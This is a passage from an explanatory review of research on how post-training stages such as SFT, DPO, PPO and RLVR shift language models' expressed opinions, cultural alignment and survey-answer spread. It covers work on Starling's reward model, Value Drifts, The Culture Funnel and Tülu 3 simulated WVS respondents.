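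The evidence is better on whose opinions the chat models match than on how far post-training moved them. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) used 94 GlobalOpinionsQA questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and averaged each model's answers over up to 24 orderings of the options. All five general-purpose models tested, including the chat version of Llama 2 7B, were closer to American than to Indian opinion. The study included no base models, so it can't confirm that post-training caused the lean.

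### Starling's ranking of countries

Ryan and colleagues also used the reward model behind Starling LM to examine opinions about countries. They collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag and which one people would never visit again. They filled in an answer to each question with each of 181 country names, then ranked the countries by reward, reversing the order for negative questions.

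The United States came second on average, behind Morocco. The reward model's ranking of the 21 countries in Gallup's polls of Americans had a Spearman correlation of 0.926 with Americans' ranking in 2017 and 0.849 in 2023. Britain, Canada and Japan were near the top of both, and North Korea was at the bottom.

These high correlations don't show that the preferences are distinctively American. The paper doesn't compare them with polls from other countries, and people in many of those countries might also rank Canada above North Korea. The full list of 181 countries looks less like American opinion, with Botswana and Senegal in the top ten and Germany below Jordan.

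The reward model's ranking of countries hardly affected Starling LM, the model trained with it. The researchers also ranked the countries for each of the nine language models, by the probability the model assigned to the same answers. Models built on the same base model had very similar rankings. Starling LM's ranking was close to those of Mistral and the other models built on it, and correlated poorly with its reward model's.

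The reward and the probability of a sentence measure different things, which may explain some of the mismatch. For example, a sentence can be improbable because the country's name is rare. But this difference doesn't explain why Starling LM's ranking stayed so close to those of the other Mistral models, since the researchers measured all of them in the same way.

The reward model also comes from a different family than Starling LM, which descends from Mistral. According to its model card, berkeley-nest's *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, its developers built it from Llama 2 7B Chat. A reward model can keep values from the model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. The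 difference remained when the preference data and training were identical. Starling's country ranking may not simply be inherited, though, since it correlated poorly with Llama 2 Chat's ranking too.

A reward model's opinions are therefore a poor guide to those of the chat model trained with it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven reward models, including Starling's, on Santurkar and colleagues' US opinion questions. The reward models' answers best matched those of people from the South with less formal education, whereas OpenAI's chat models had resembled educated liberals. This result too may partly reflect how evenly the groups' answers are spread.

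### Why a reward can leave opinions untouched

Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward answers with a high reward, but a penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting point. Christian and colleagues give the ideal result of this process:

tuned probability of answer y to prompt x = (1/Z) × starting probability × exp(β × r(x, y))

Here r is the reward, β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model can name only Canada or Iraq as the best country to visit, the starting model is equally likely to name either, the reward for Canada is higher by 2, and β is 0.5. The log-odds of Canada over Iraq then rise by 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the probability of Canada rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

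The formula describes an ideal model that has fully learned the reward for every possible prompt, but actual training covers only a limited set of prompts. If no prompt involves an opinion about countries, the reward model never scores Canada against Iraq, and nothing directly changes the starting model's preference between them. Training on other prompts can still change that preference indirectly, because all answers depend on the same parameters. Starling's preference data contained 183,000 chat prompts, The Decoder reported. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training didn't cover questions about countries. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they don't report searching the data for such questions.

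The same reasoning applies to languages. If a reward model scored Arabic answers exactly as it scored their English translations, and training covered both languages, training would ideally shift the log-odds equally in both, which is uniform transfer. If all the training prompts are in English, the reward model never scores an Arabic answer, and any change in Arabic has to transfer from English. The base model's Arabic opinions might then survive because the effects of English training did not transfer to them.

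### Language skill and opinion

Languages other than English made up 13.1% of the SFT data for Tülu, but only about 0.1% of UltraChat, the SFT data for Zephyr. The Tülu messages were in 51 languages, and the most common after English were Spanish (2.5%) and French (2.3%). Most of the non-English messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users.

These differences coincided with differences in skill. On multiple-choice reading comprehension in nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Korean and Swahili, post-training brought significant gains in most languages and no significant losses. On a harder task, copying the answer to a question out of a passage, Tülu improved in six of the nine languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six. All four chat models got worse at this task in Bengali, which accounted for only 71 messages in the Tülu data and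 none in UltraChat.

But Tülu and Zephyr had similar shifts in opinion. A larger share of other languages in the SFT data was associated with better reading comprehension in those languages, but it did not prevent the move away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion. A model may therefore read Arabic better after post-training but agree less with Jordanians.

All of the opinion results come from English prompts. Ryan and colleagues tested nine languages for reading, but for opinions they used the default prompt of Durmus and colleagues, who had translated the questions only in a separate experiment. The 4.2-point change for Jordan therefore means that the models' English answers became less like Jordanian opinion relative to American opinion. Their Arabic answers may have moved by the same amount, further or not at all. The study didn't compare opinions across prompt languages, so it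 can't show that post-training reduced the differences between them.

Repeating the survey in Arabic before and after post-training would measure the gap, but some of the change might come from the model understanding Arabic better rather than from a change of opinion.

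## Which training stage sets a model's values

Ryan and colleagues could not tell whether SFT or RLHF had shifted Llama 2 Chat's answers, because Meta did not release the model from between the two stages. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained base models themselves so they could test them at intervals. In their experiments, SFT did most to set the models' stances, and preference optimization on widely used data changed them much less. But their SFT data was in English and they did not compare answers across languages, so the study tracks when a model's expressed values change but does not measure differences between languages.

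### Drift magnitude and drift time

Bhatia and colleagues took their test questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts, many about values, that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. They kept 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, the death penalty, religion and climate change. One is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model answers in its own words, which avoids the trouble base models have with multiple-choice questions.

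Each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, writes five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral, and the averages give the checkpoint's stance on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

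The drift magnitude of a stance is its probability at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. The probabilities of the three stances add up to 1, so their drift magnitudes add up to 0. The drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point. Drift time means little when the magnitude is near zero, since a probability that never changes is always close to its peak.

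When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on the WildChat dataset, neutral answers about immigration had a drift magnitude of 0.38 and a drift time of 0.09. A neutral probability that started at 0.40, for example, would have ended at 0.78 and come close to its peak after 9% of the training. The researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 of about 6,000 steps, so 0.09 is roughly the shortest drift time they could have recorded. By the first checkpoint, the model had seen about 64,000 of the 256,000 training examples, and most of the change may have happened even earlier.

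### WildChat and Alpaca

Bhatia and colleagues took four base models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, and fine-tuned each separately on two SFT datasets. The first was the English part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The second was Alpaca, which contains about 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

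The same base model took different stances depending on the dataset it was trained on. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on Alpaca barely changed its probability of a neutral answer (+0.01) but raised its probability of a supportive one by 0.15. Across the other models and topics, WildChat similarly led to more neutral answers and Alpaca to more supportive ones.

These differences match the stances in the datasets. The researchers searched each dataset for examples similar to the test questions and classified their stances in the same way. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Both datasets were meant to make models follow instructions and hold a conversation, not to teach values.

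Some of what the models learned was probably a style of answering more than opinions. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers, so the models were largely copying ChatGPT's habit of declining to take sides. Alpaca's supportive answers may partly reflect agreeableness, since the topics a model could support include both the death penalty and gender equality.

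When a model declines to answer a question about abortion in both English and Arabic, its measured language gap is zero, even if it would give different answers when forced to choose. SFT on data like WildChat could therefore appear to flatten values while hiding a difference left by pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues did not test for this.

### The value gap in preference data

The researchers next applied preference optimization to their fine-tuned models, using two popular datasets of about 61,000 answer pairs each. In UltraFeedback, an AI model rated the answers, and in HH-RLHF, people chose the better one. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization). Like DPO, SimPO trains directly on pairs, but it doesn't compare the model with its starting version. It trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected answer,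 by a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal or absent, which is a little too strong. With UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration from Alpaca. Still, most shifts were small compared with those from WildChat.

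Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers usually express nearly the same values. They measure this gap as the straight-line distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. Suppose GPT-4o assigns the preferred answer probabilities of 0.8 for support, 0.1 for neutral and 0.1 for opposition, and the rejected answer 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The value gap is then √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. An answer that certainly supports immigration and one that certainly opposes it would have a gap of 1.41. In both datasets, most pairs had a very small gap, and the answers differed mainly in length, tone or style.

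The formula for DPO shows why such pairs teach a model little about values. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, β is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls only when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. If both answers favour immigration, a general shift toward favouring it raises both logarithms by about the same amount, and the changes cancel. If the preferred answer is also more detailed, a shift toward detail raises only the first logarithm, so the model learns to give more detail.

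### Widening the value gap

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a preference dataset with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics from the two ordinary datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supporting and one opposing answer to each. One version of the dataset always labeled the supporting answer as preferred, and the other always labeled it as rejected. The table gives the results for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

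| Topic | Stance of preferred answers | Change in that stance with PPO | With DPO | With SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

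DPO greatly changed this model's stances, so preference optimization can override the values set by SFT if the data contains a clear contrast. Other researchers have used DPO to change a model's politics with party manifestos, which offer a similarly strong contrast.

The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift. They argue that DPO amplifies stances the model already holds and only partly instils new ones. But on abortion and the death penalty, DPO moved the model further toward opposition than toward support, and the 0.90 shift on abortion was close to the maximum possible.

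The researchers suggest that SimPO has a small effect because of its margin, as training changes the model little once the preferred answer is far enough ahead. But their learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, was 20 times higher for DPO than for SimPO and PPO. Equal learning rates would not have made the comparison fair either, because the three methods work on different scales. Still, some of the difference may come from this setting, which the researchers did not vary.

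PPO also had a much larger effect on a model fine-tuned on Alpaca. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, PPO raised opposition by 0.37 and DPO by 0.26. (The paper reports identical magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, so one set must be a mistake, and it is unclear which model they describe.) One possible reason is that PPO learns only from answers the model writes. A model trained on WildChat seldom argues against immigration, so the reward model has few such answers to reward, while a model trained on Alpaca argues for one side more often. PPO therefore does not always preserve the values from SFT, and which algorithm changes a model most depends partly on the fine-tuned model it starts from.

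### Whether SFT matters most only because it comes first

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that SFT's large effect in *Value Drifts* is not due to its coming before preference optimization. SFT always comes first in *Value Drifts*, so its effect might have been large because the base model had not yet learned to be an assistant. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey questions to which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied the share of answers from each group to compare a model's leaning with that of its training data.

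On the questions covered in training, models became more one-sided than their data. For instance, a dataset with 70% Democratic answers produced a model that agreed with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it matched either party. The effect was strongest after SFT alone or when DPO was the last training stage. Models shifted in the same direction on other questions, but less.

Liu and colleagues then tried to undo these preferences. They started from 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers ranged from almost fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of SFT brought every version back to an even split when between 40% and 60% of the new data was Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach an even split. So even when SFT was not the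 first stage, it changed preferences more readily than DPO.

The experiments used only American survey questions and did not compare languages. Liu and colleagues also did not score the base models, so it is unclear how much of a preference came from pretraining. They did find that opinions from the first stage still affected the final models. Models with the same final leaning differed in how easily a prompt could change their answers, and those with a clear partisan leaning after the first stage usually resisted more than those that had started out balanced.

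Evidence from a much larger model family points the same way, though it concerns safety. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with SFT alone. On tests of refusals, unsafe answers, cheating and ethical dilemmas, these models behaved much like the finished ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team attributes this behavior to the combination of pretraining and SFT, and does not extend the finding to other developers' models.

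### What the base model contributes

Bhatia and colleagues chose not to study pretraining, so their finding that SFT sets a model's values does not mean that the base model had none. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data and checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish the data for each stage. They prompted the checkpoints to respond to 239 political statements from European voting guides. The base model already leaned the same way as the SFT and DPO versions, for instance in favour of a larger welfare state and stronger environmental protection, though its answers were weaker and less consistent.

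The post-training data contained less politics than the pretraining data, but it was more one-sided. Across four pretraining datasets, an average of about 5.4% of documents had a clear political leaning, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In OLMo 3's SFT and DPO data, the average was about 2.5%, but there were 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the SFT data and 4.5 in the DPO data.

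Ceron and colleagues also compared the data's leaning with the model's on eight policy issues. The correlation was 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model and rose to 0.96 after SFT. They conclude that pretraining had already established the match. But the SFT and DPO data lean in the same direction as the pretraining data, so we can't tell from a high correlation which stage produced the final model's views. A clearer test would use SFT data that leans the other way. WildChat comes closer to this, since its many neutral answers could replace a base model's leaning instead of reinforcing it.

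Some differences from pretraining persist through ordinary post-training. Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based reward models favoured words about achievement, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. They traced this contrast to the pretrained language models and found it again in the post-trained versions. In all 21 comparisons between a post-trained Llama 3 and a post-trained Gemma 2, the Llama model was more inclined than the Gemma model to choose "freedom" over "love" as the greatest thing ever. The prompts were in English, and the two developers' post-training may have contributed to the contrast, but the results make it unlikely that SFT simply overwrites whatever pretraining left.

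Most of these experiments use small models and SFT data chosen by the researchers. With the released checkpoints of Tülu 3, researchers can study the same question in a full post-training recipe.

### How much culture the training data contains

If the SFT data largely determines a model's stances, its contents matter for every language the model uses. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue that cultural content declines sharply between pretraining and post-training. They used Cohere's language model Command A to tag 5.6 million samples from training datasets, benchmarks and real conversations. The tags covered each sample's subject, task, location, language and type of cultural content, if any.

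| Dataset | Stage | Share tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | SFT | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference optimization | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training on reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | SFT | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference optimization | 50.3% |

The first four datasets are widely used and support the funnel idea. In the other two, people from many countries wrote the prompts, and the cultural shares are far higher. Low shares therefore result from how developers choose their data, and post-training does not make them unavoidable.

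Even among the first four datasets, the decline is not steady. Sahu and colleagues write that UltraFeedback contains less cultural content than the SFT data, Dolci, but their own totals show that it contains more. The difference comes from mathematics prompts, which make up 42% of the tagged prompts in Dolci and 4% of those in UltraFeedback. Without them, the shares of cultural content would be almost the same, about 18% for Dolci and 19% for UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback does have the lower share within 7 of the 11 subject areas, so the claim is partly true when similar prompts are compared, though it is false for the datasets as a whole.

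The large drop after pretraining is also hard to measure. Sahu and colleagues sampled 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each of the other languages, so English made up only about 12% of their sample, although it is by far the largest language in the full dataset. The 65% therefore describes an artificially balanced sample, and the share in a model's actual pretraining data could be quite different.

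They also tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only the user's prompts in the post-training data. A web page of several thousand words has many more chances to mention a holiday or a local custom than a one-line request. But they left code and tool use out of Dolci because these contain little culture, and this exclusion makes Dolci's share of cultural content look higher than it is.

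Another problem is that people often disagree about what counts as cultural. Sahu and colleagues asked three native speakers per language to tag prompts from the Aya Dataset. Their agreement on the culture tag, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement between Command A and the majority of the annotators ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. The annotators had to choose among several types of culture, and they might have agreed more on whether a prompt was cultural at all. They checked only prompts, so the tags on long pretraining documents remain untested.

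These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but a fall from 65% to below 20% is probably too large to be entirely an artefact. Part of the fall occurs because developers fill post-training data with mathematics, code and science, but the share tagged as cultural also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, it was 88% in CulturaX, 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback.

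As Sahu and colleagues included more of a dataset's languages in their count, the number of places mentioned kept growing, but the share of cultural content stopped rising. Translated mathematics problems, for instance, add a language but no information about the people who speak it.

### Cultural content and values

*The Culture Funnel* measures cultural content rather than values. A request to add up the cost of a wedding in rupees counts as cultural, as do about 95% of translation requests. Much more of the cultural content concerns facts and customs than moral or political attitudes. So a post-training dataset could lose most of its references to festivals and food without changing how a model answers questions about divorce.

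Data without cultural content can still transmit values. Liu and colleagues had models with strong partisan or religious leanings answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. In every comparison, the smaller model's opinions moved toward those of the model that supplied the answers. Developers often use AI-generated answers in post-training, so a mathematics dataset labeled as having no cultural content may still affect what a model says about politics. Nobody has shown that this effect carries over from English to other languages in the same way.

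Sahu and colleagues also tested whether their tags could improve training. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages, which gave 3.1 million examples, and used these to train Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the finished assistant on only the 15% of examples tagged as cultural. In the other, they trained the base model on all the examples, with the tags added to the text. They left out some tags at random so that the model would not depend on them.

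| Test | Extra training on cultural examples | Tags added to all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judging behaviour by a country's norms (NormAd) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Everyday cultural knowledge (BLEnD) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Selecting the cultural examples barely helped, and it lowered mathematics scores by 5 percentage points. The benefit may have been small because the examples were translations, so even the Hindi ones contained only what somebody had asked in English. Adding tags worked better, but the effect on NormAd depended on how the model answered. The tags produced a gain of 8 points in tests in several languages where the model answered at once. When it wrote out its reasoning first, they lowered its accuracy from 68.6% to 64.7%. The figures come from single training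 runs, and the tags also described subject, task, location and language, so the gain may not be due to the cultural tags.

NormAd tests whether a model can identify what people in a country consider polite, which it could learn to do without adopting their values. Sahu and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural knowledge from pretraining a model loses during post-training.

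## Survey answers from the Llama 3.1 base model to Tulu 3

The Allen Institute for AI built the assistant Tülu 3 from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 and released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) uses the 70-billion-parameter copies to study the spread of responses. Supervised fine-tuning cut the spread in half, and the spread fell most for countries outside the West. The study follows one base model through every stage of post-training, with questions about values and respondents from twelve countries, but it does not measure differences between languages because all the prompts were in English.

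*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes the training recipe. SFT used 939,344 prompts, about half of them on mathematics or programming and 100,000 from the multilingual Aya collection. DPO followed, and the last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewarded the model only for answers that a program could confirm as correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The developers targeted skills such as reasoning, coding and safety, not opinions.

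### Spread and accuracy in a simulated survey

Ziaei describes each simulated person in about 60 words, based on a real WVS respondent. The description includes their age, sex, country and religion, how much they trust others and take part in community life, and roughly where they fall on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The model then has to answer a survey question as that person would, with a single number.

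The test covers 10,000 pairs of a respondent and a question. The six questions are about how important family is, whether men make better political leaders than women, how much confidence the respondent has in religious institutions and in the government, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The last two questions use a scale from 1 to 10, and the other four use a scale from 1 to 4.

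The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by the standard deviation of the respondents' answers. Ziaei calculates it for each country and question, then averages the results. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, while 0 means the model gives the same answer for everyone in a country.

Suppose six of ten people answer 1 and four answer 4. Their standard deviation is 1.47. Three made-up models might simulate them like this:

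| Made-up model | Correct answers out of 10 | Standard deviation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 for four people picked at random | 5.2 on average | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Answers 4 for one person who did answer 4 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Answers 1 for everyone | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A model that picks at random from the population's answers reproduces their distribution perfectly but is right least often. A model predicts individuals most accurately by choosing the most common answer among people who fit the description. This hides the minority who would answer differently, so accuracy can rise while the spread of answers falls.

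*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that, like language models, ordinary supervised models trained to predict survey answers lost variance. Part of the loss probably comes from trying to predict individuals from limited information.

### From base model to finished assistant

The table shows the results for the four copies. The distance is the Wasserstein distance between each copy's answers and people's, so a lower value means a closer match.

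| Stage | Accuracy | Distance | Spread ratio | Ratio, Western countries | Ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After RLVR (final) | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

SFT removed half the spread and added only 0.9 points of accuracy. The later stages changed little, which fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that SFT has the most influence on a model's stances. The ratio also fell, to 0.71, in Meta's own assistant version of the same base model.

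None of the four copies was more accurate than a rule that ignores the descriptions and gives every respondent the most common answer to each question, which would have been right 52.6% of the time.

Ziaei's Western group consists of Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The non-Western group consists of Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The two groups had similar spread in the base model, but after SFT the non-Western countries kept about half as much of their spread as the Western ones. The average size of the errors was similar for both groups, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

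Most of the other assistants in the study had a similar gap of at least 0.20 between the two groups. The exception was Qwen 3.5 9B, with a gap of at most 0.08, so post-training does not always affect the groups this differently. Ziaei suggests that non-Western countries fare worse because pretraining data covers them less well, but did not measure that coverage.

The ratio measures variation within countries, not the "cross-cultural variance" in the paper's subtitle, so it can fall whether differences between countries shrink, persist or grow.

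### Fine-tuning on the survey itself

Ziaei also trained some models further on 15 other WVS questions. The paper's most striking figures come from these models, so those figures do not measure the effect of ordinary post-training on Tülu 3.

One model started from the DPO stage of Tülu 3 and was trained with another round of DPO on 100,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer was a respondent's own, and the rejected one was a different answer from another respondent to the same question. Accuracy on the six test questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, while the spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The distance to human answers also fell, from 0.69 to 0.55, because the model's typical answers moved closer to people's even though its answers varied less.

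This model kept only 11% of the spread in people's answers for Nigeria and 16% for Ethiopia, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries. Yet it predicted Nigerians' answers correctly 60.9% of the time, more often than for any of the Western countries. When asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife, it answered 1 ("never") for all 1,544 respondents. People's average answer was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria, so the model erased differences between countries as well as within them. GPT-4o also kept 0% of the spread on this question without any survey training, which suggests that ordinary post-training can produce the same result.

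All these tests used temperature 0, at which a model always gives its most probable answer. This could hide variation. If, for a certain kind of person, a model gives the answer 4 a probability of 0.3 and another answer a higher one, it will never answer 4 at temperature 0 but will do so 30% of the time at temperature 1. Ziaei therefore repeated the test at temperature 1. Only 3.7% of the survey-trained Tülu model's answers changed, and its ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For a survey-trained version of Qwen 3.5 9B, 7.1% of answers changed, and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

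These models had therefore come to put nearly all their probability on one answer for each described person. Predicting survey answers doesn't have to lead to this, because a model that had learned the true share of each answer for every description would regain the full human spread at temperature 1. Ziaei did not run the temperature test on the ordinary Tülu 3 copies, so some of the spread lost after SFT might still be recoverable from them.

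Rewarding common answers made the ratio worse, lowering it from 0.73 to 0.21 in Qwen 3.5 9B. Ziaei trained the model with reinforcement learning, and the reward for an answer depended on how many respondents in that country had chosen it. In the made-up survey, an answer of 1 would earn the full reward and an answer of 4 would earn two thirds of it, so the best strategy would be to answer 1 every time.

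Sending 5% of the prompts to a different model partly remedied the problem. This second model was the ordinary chat version of Qwen 3.5 9B, with no training on the survey, although Ziaei calls it "unaligned". On the 8,005 pairs held out for this test, the mixture raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 and reduced the distance to human answers from 0.54 to 0.51, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

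Some of this recovery may be superficial, because a few extreme answers can raise a standard deviation a lot. Suppose one model answers 1 for all 100 Nigerians on the question about wife-beating, and a second model changes five of those answers to 10. The standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.96, almost the same as the human figure of 1.99. But the average would be only 1.45, well below the human average of 2.23, and no answers would fall between 1 and 10.

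### Noise and prompts

The base model's ratio of 1.22 may also partly reflect noise, like the near-random answers of the base models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. Random answers on a scale from 1 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.87. On the question about wife-beating, a model that guessed at random would have a ratio of 1.44 for Nigeria and 1.66 for Bangladesh, so its answers would look more diverse than those of the people it was simulating. Random guesses also don't depend on the country, which could help explain why the two groups of countries were level.

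The base model still did better than chance, with 50.3% of its answers correct versus about 20% for random answers. Its distance to human answers was also the lowest of all 16 models in the study, including those trained on the survey. But its average error was 1.12 points on the answer scale, compared with 0.93 after SFT. Like the made-up model that picks at random, it seems to have produced a fairly realistic mix of answers while often assigning them to the wrong people.

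Ziaei also estimated how much answers should vary given the descriptions, by comparing WVS respondents with nearly identical descriptions. A predictor that gave each such group its true average answer would have a spread ratio of only about 0.31. Even the SFT model's answers varied more than this predictor's would, and the base model's varied about four times as much as the predictor's.

The survey-trained Tülu model fell below the corresponding estimates for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, and Ziaei concludes that it ignored useful information about people there. That may be true, but the estimate is a rough guide because the models had to answer in whole numbers rather than averages. If the most common answer is the same for every description, a model is most accurate when it always gives that answer, which makes the ratio 0.

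The fall from 1.22 to 0.59 therefore combines a loss of realistic disagreement with a loss of noise, and the study can't separate the two. One test would be whether, within a country, the base model gave higher answers for people who had themselves answered higher. None of the study's four measures tests this directly.

The prompt format also differed between models. The base model received plain text to complete, containing the description, the question and the word "Answer", while the other models received chat instructions to simulate a survey respondent. The change in the ratio after SFT may therefore be partly due to the format. This doesn't affect comparisons among SFT, DPO and RLVR, which all used chat instructions.

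An experiment with GPT-4o shows how much the prompt can matter. Ziaei first used the ordinary prompt, then asked the model how likely each answer was for a given description and drew an answer at random according to those probabilities.

| GPT-4o | Accuracy | Distance | Spread ratio | Ratio, Western countries | Ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 51.2% | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
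| Stated probabilities | 39.5% | 0.57 | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.35 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o resembled Tülu 3 after SFT. When it was prompted to state probabilities, its ratio was above 1, the gap between the two groups of countries almost disappeared, and its answers were closer to the human distribution, much as in the Llama base model. Part of the extra spread was clearly noise, because GPT-4o's answers on the importance of family varied twice as much as people's, which mostly agree. But post-training had not removed GPT-4o's ability to give varied answers. The same might be true of Tülu 3, but Ziaei did not try this prompt on it.

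Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, made a broader comparison of 13 pairs of base and chat models, using a method suited to each kind. They read the base models' probabilities directly and asked the chat models to state percentages. The effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. On questions with broad agreement, post-training brought the models up to 40 points closer to the human distribution, on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming people split evenly across the answers and 100 is a perfect match. On the most divided questions, the base models were closer. Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by narrowing the models' answers.

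This supports part of Ziaei's conclusion, since the chat models did worse on divided questions even when they could state percentages. It also suggests that a single average can mislead, because losing the spread of answers does little harm on a question like the importance of family but much more on one that divides a country. Hu and colleagues also used only English questions.

### Whether convergence begins in pretraining

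Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn during pretraining to give similar answers, and that post-training only reveals and strengthens this tendency. They did not study surveys or values. They gave Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models 100 open-ended requests, such as naming three instrumental songs for a rainy night, and collected 50 answers to each. They measured how similar in meaning the answers to each request were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

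For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the average similarity was 0.73 after SFT, 0.82 after DPO and 0.82 in the final model, so the answers were already alike before DPO. But the test excluded the base models because they need special prompts to answer such requests. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether SFT caused the similarity.

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the format "[topic] is a [image]". The model then wrote 100 metaphors about each of five topics. For most topics it favoured one image, such as a river for time or a photograph for nostalgia. The training examples contained neither the topics nor these images, so the researchers infer that the preferences came from pretraining.

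They next added one metaphor about each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was 1% to 12%. When it used an odd image, such as "time is a sandwich", the model did not reproduce it at all.

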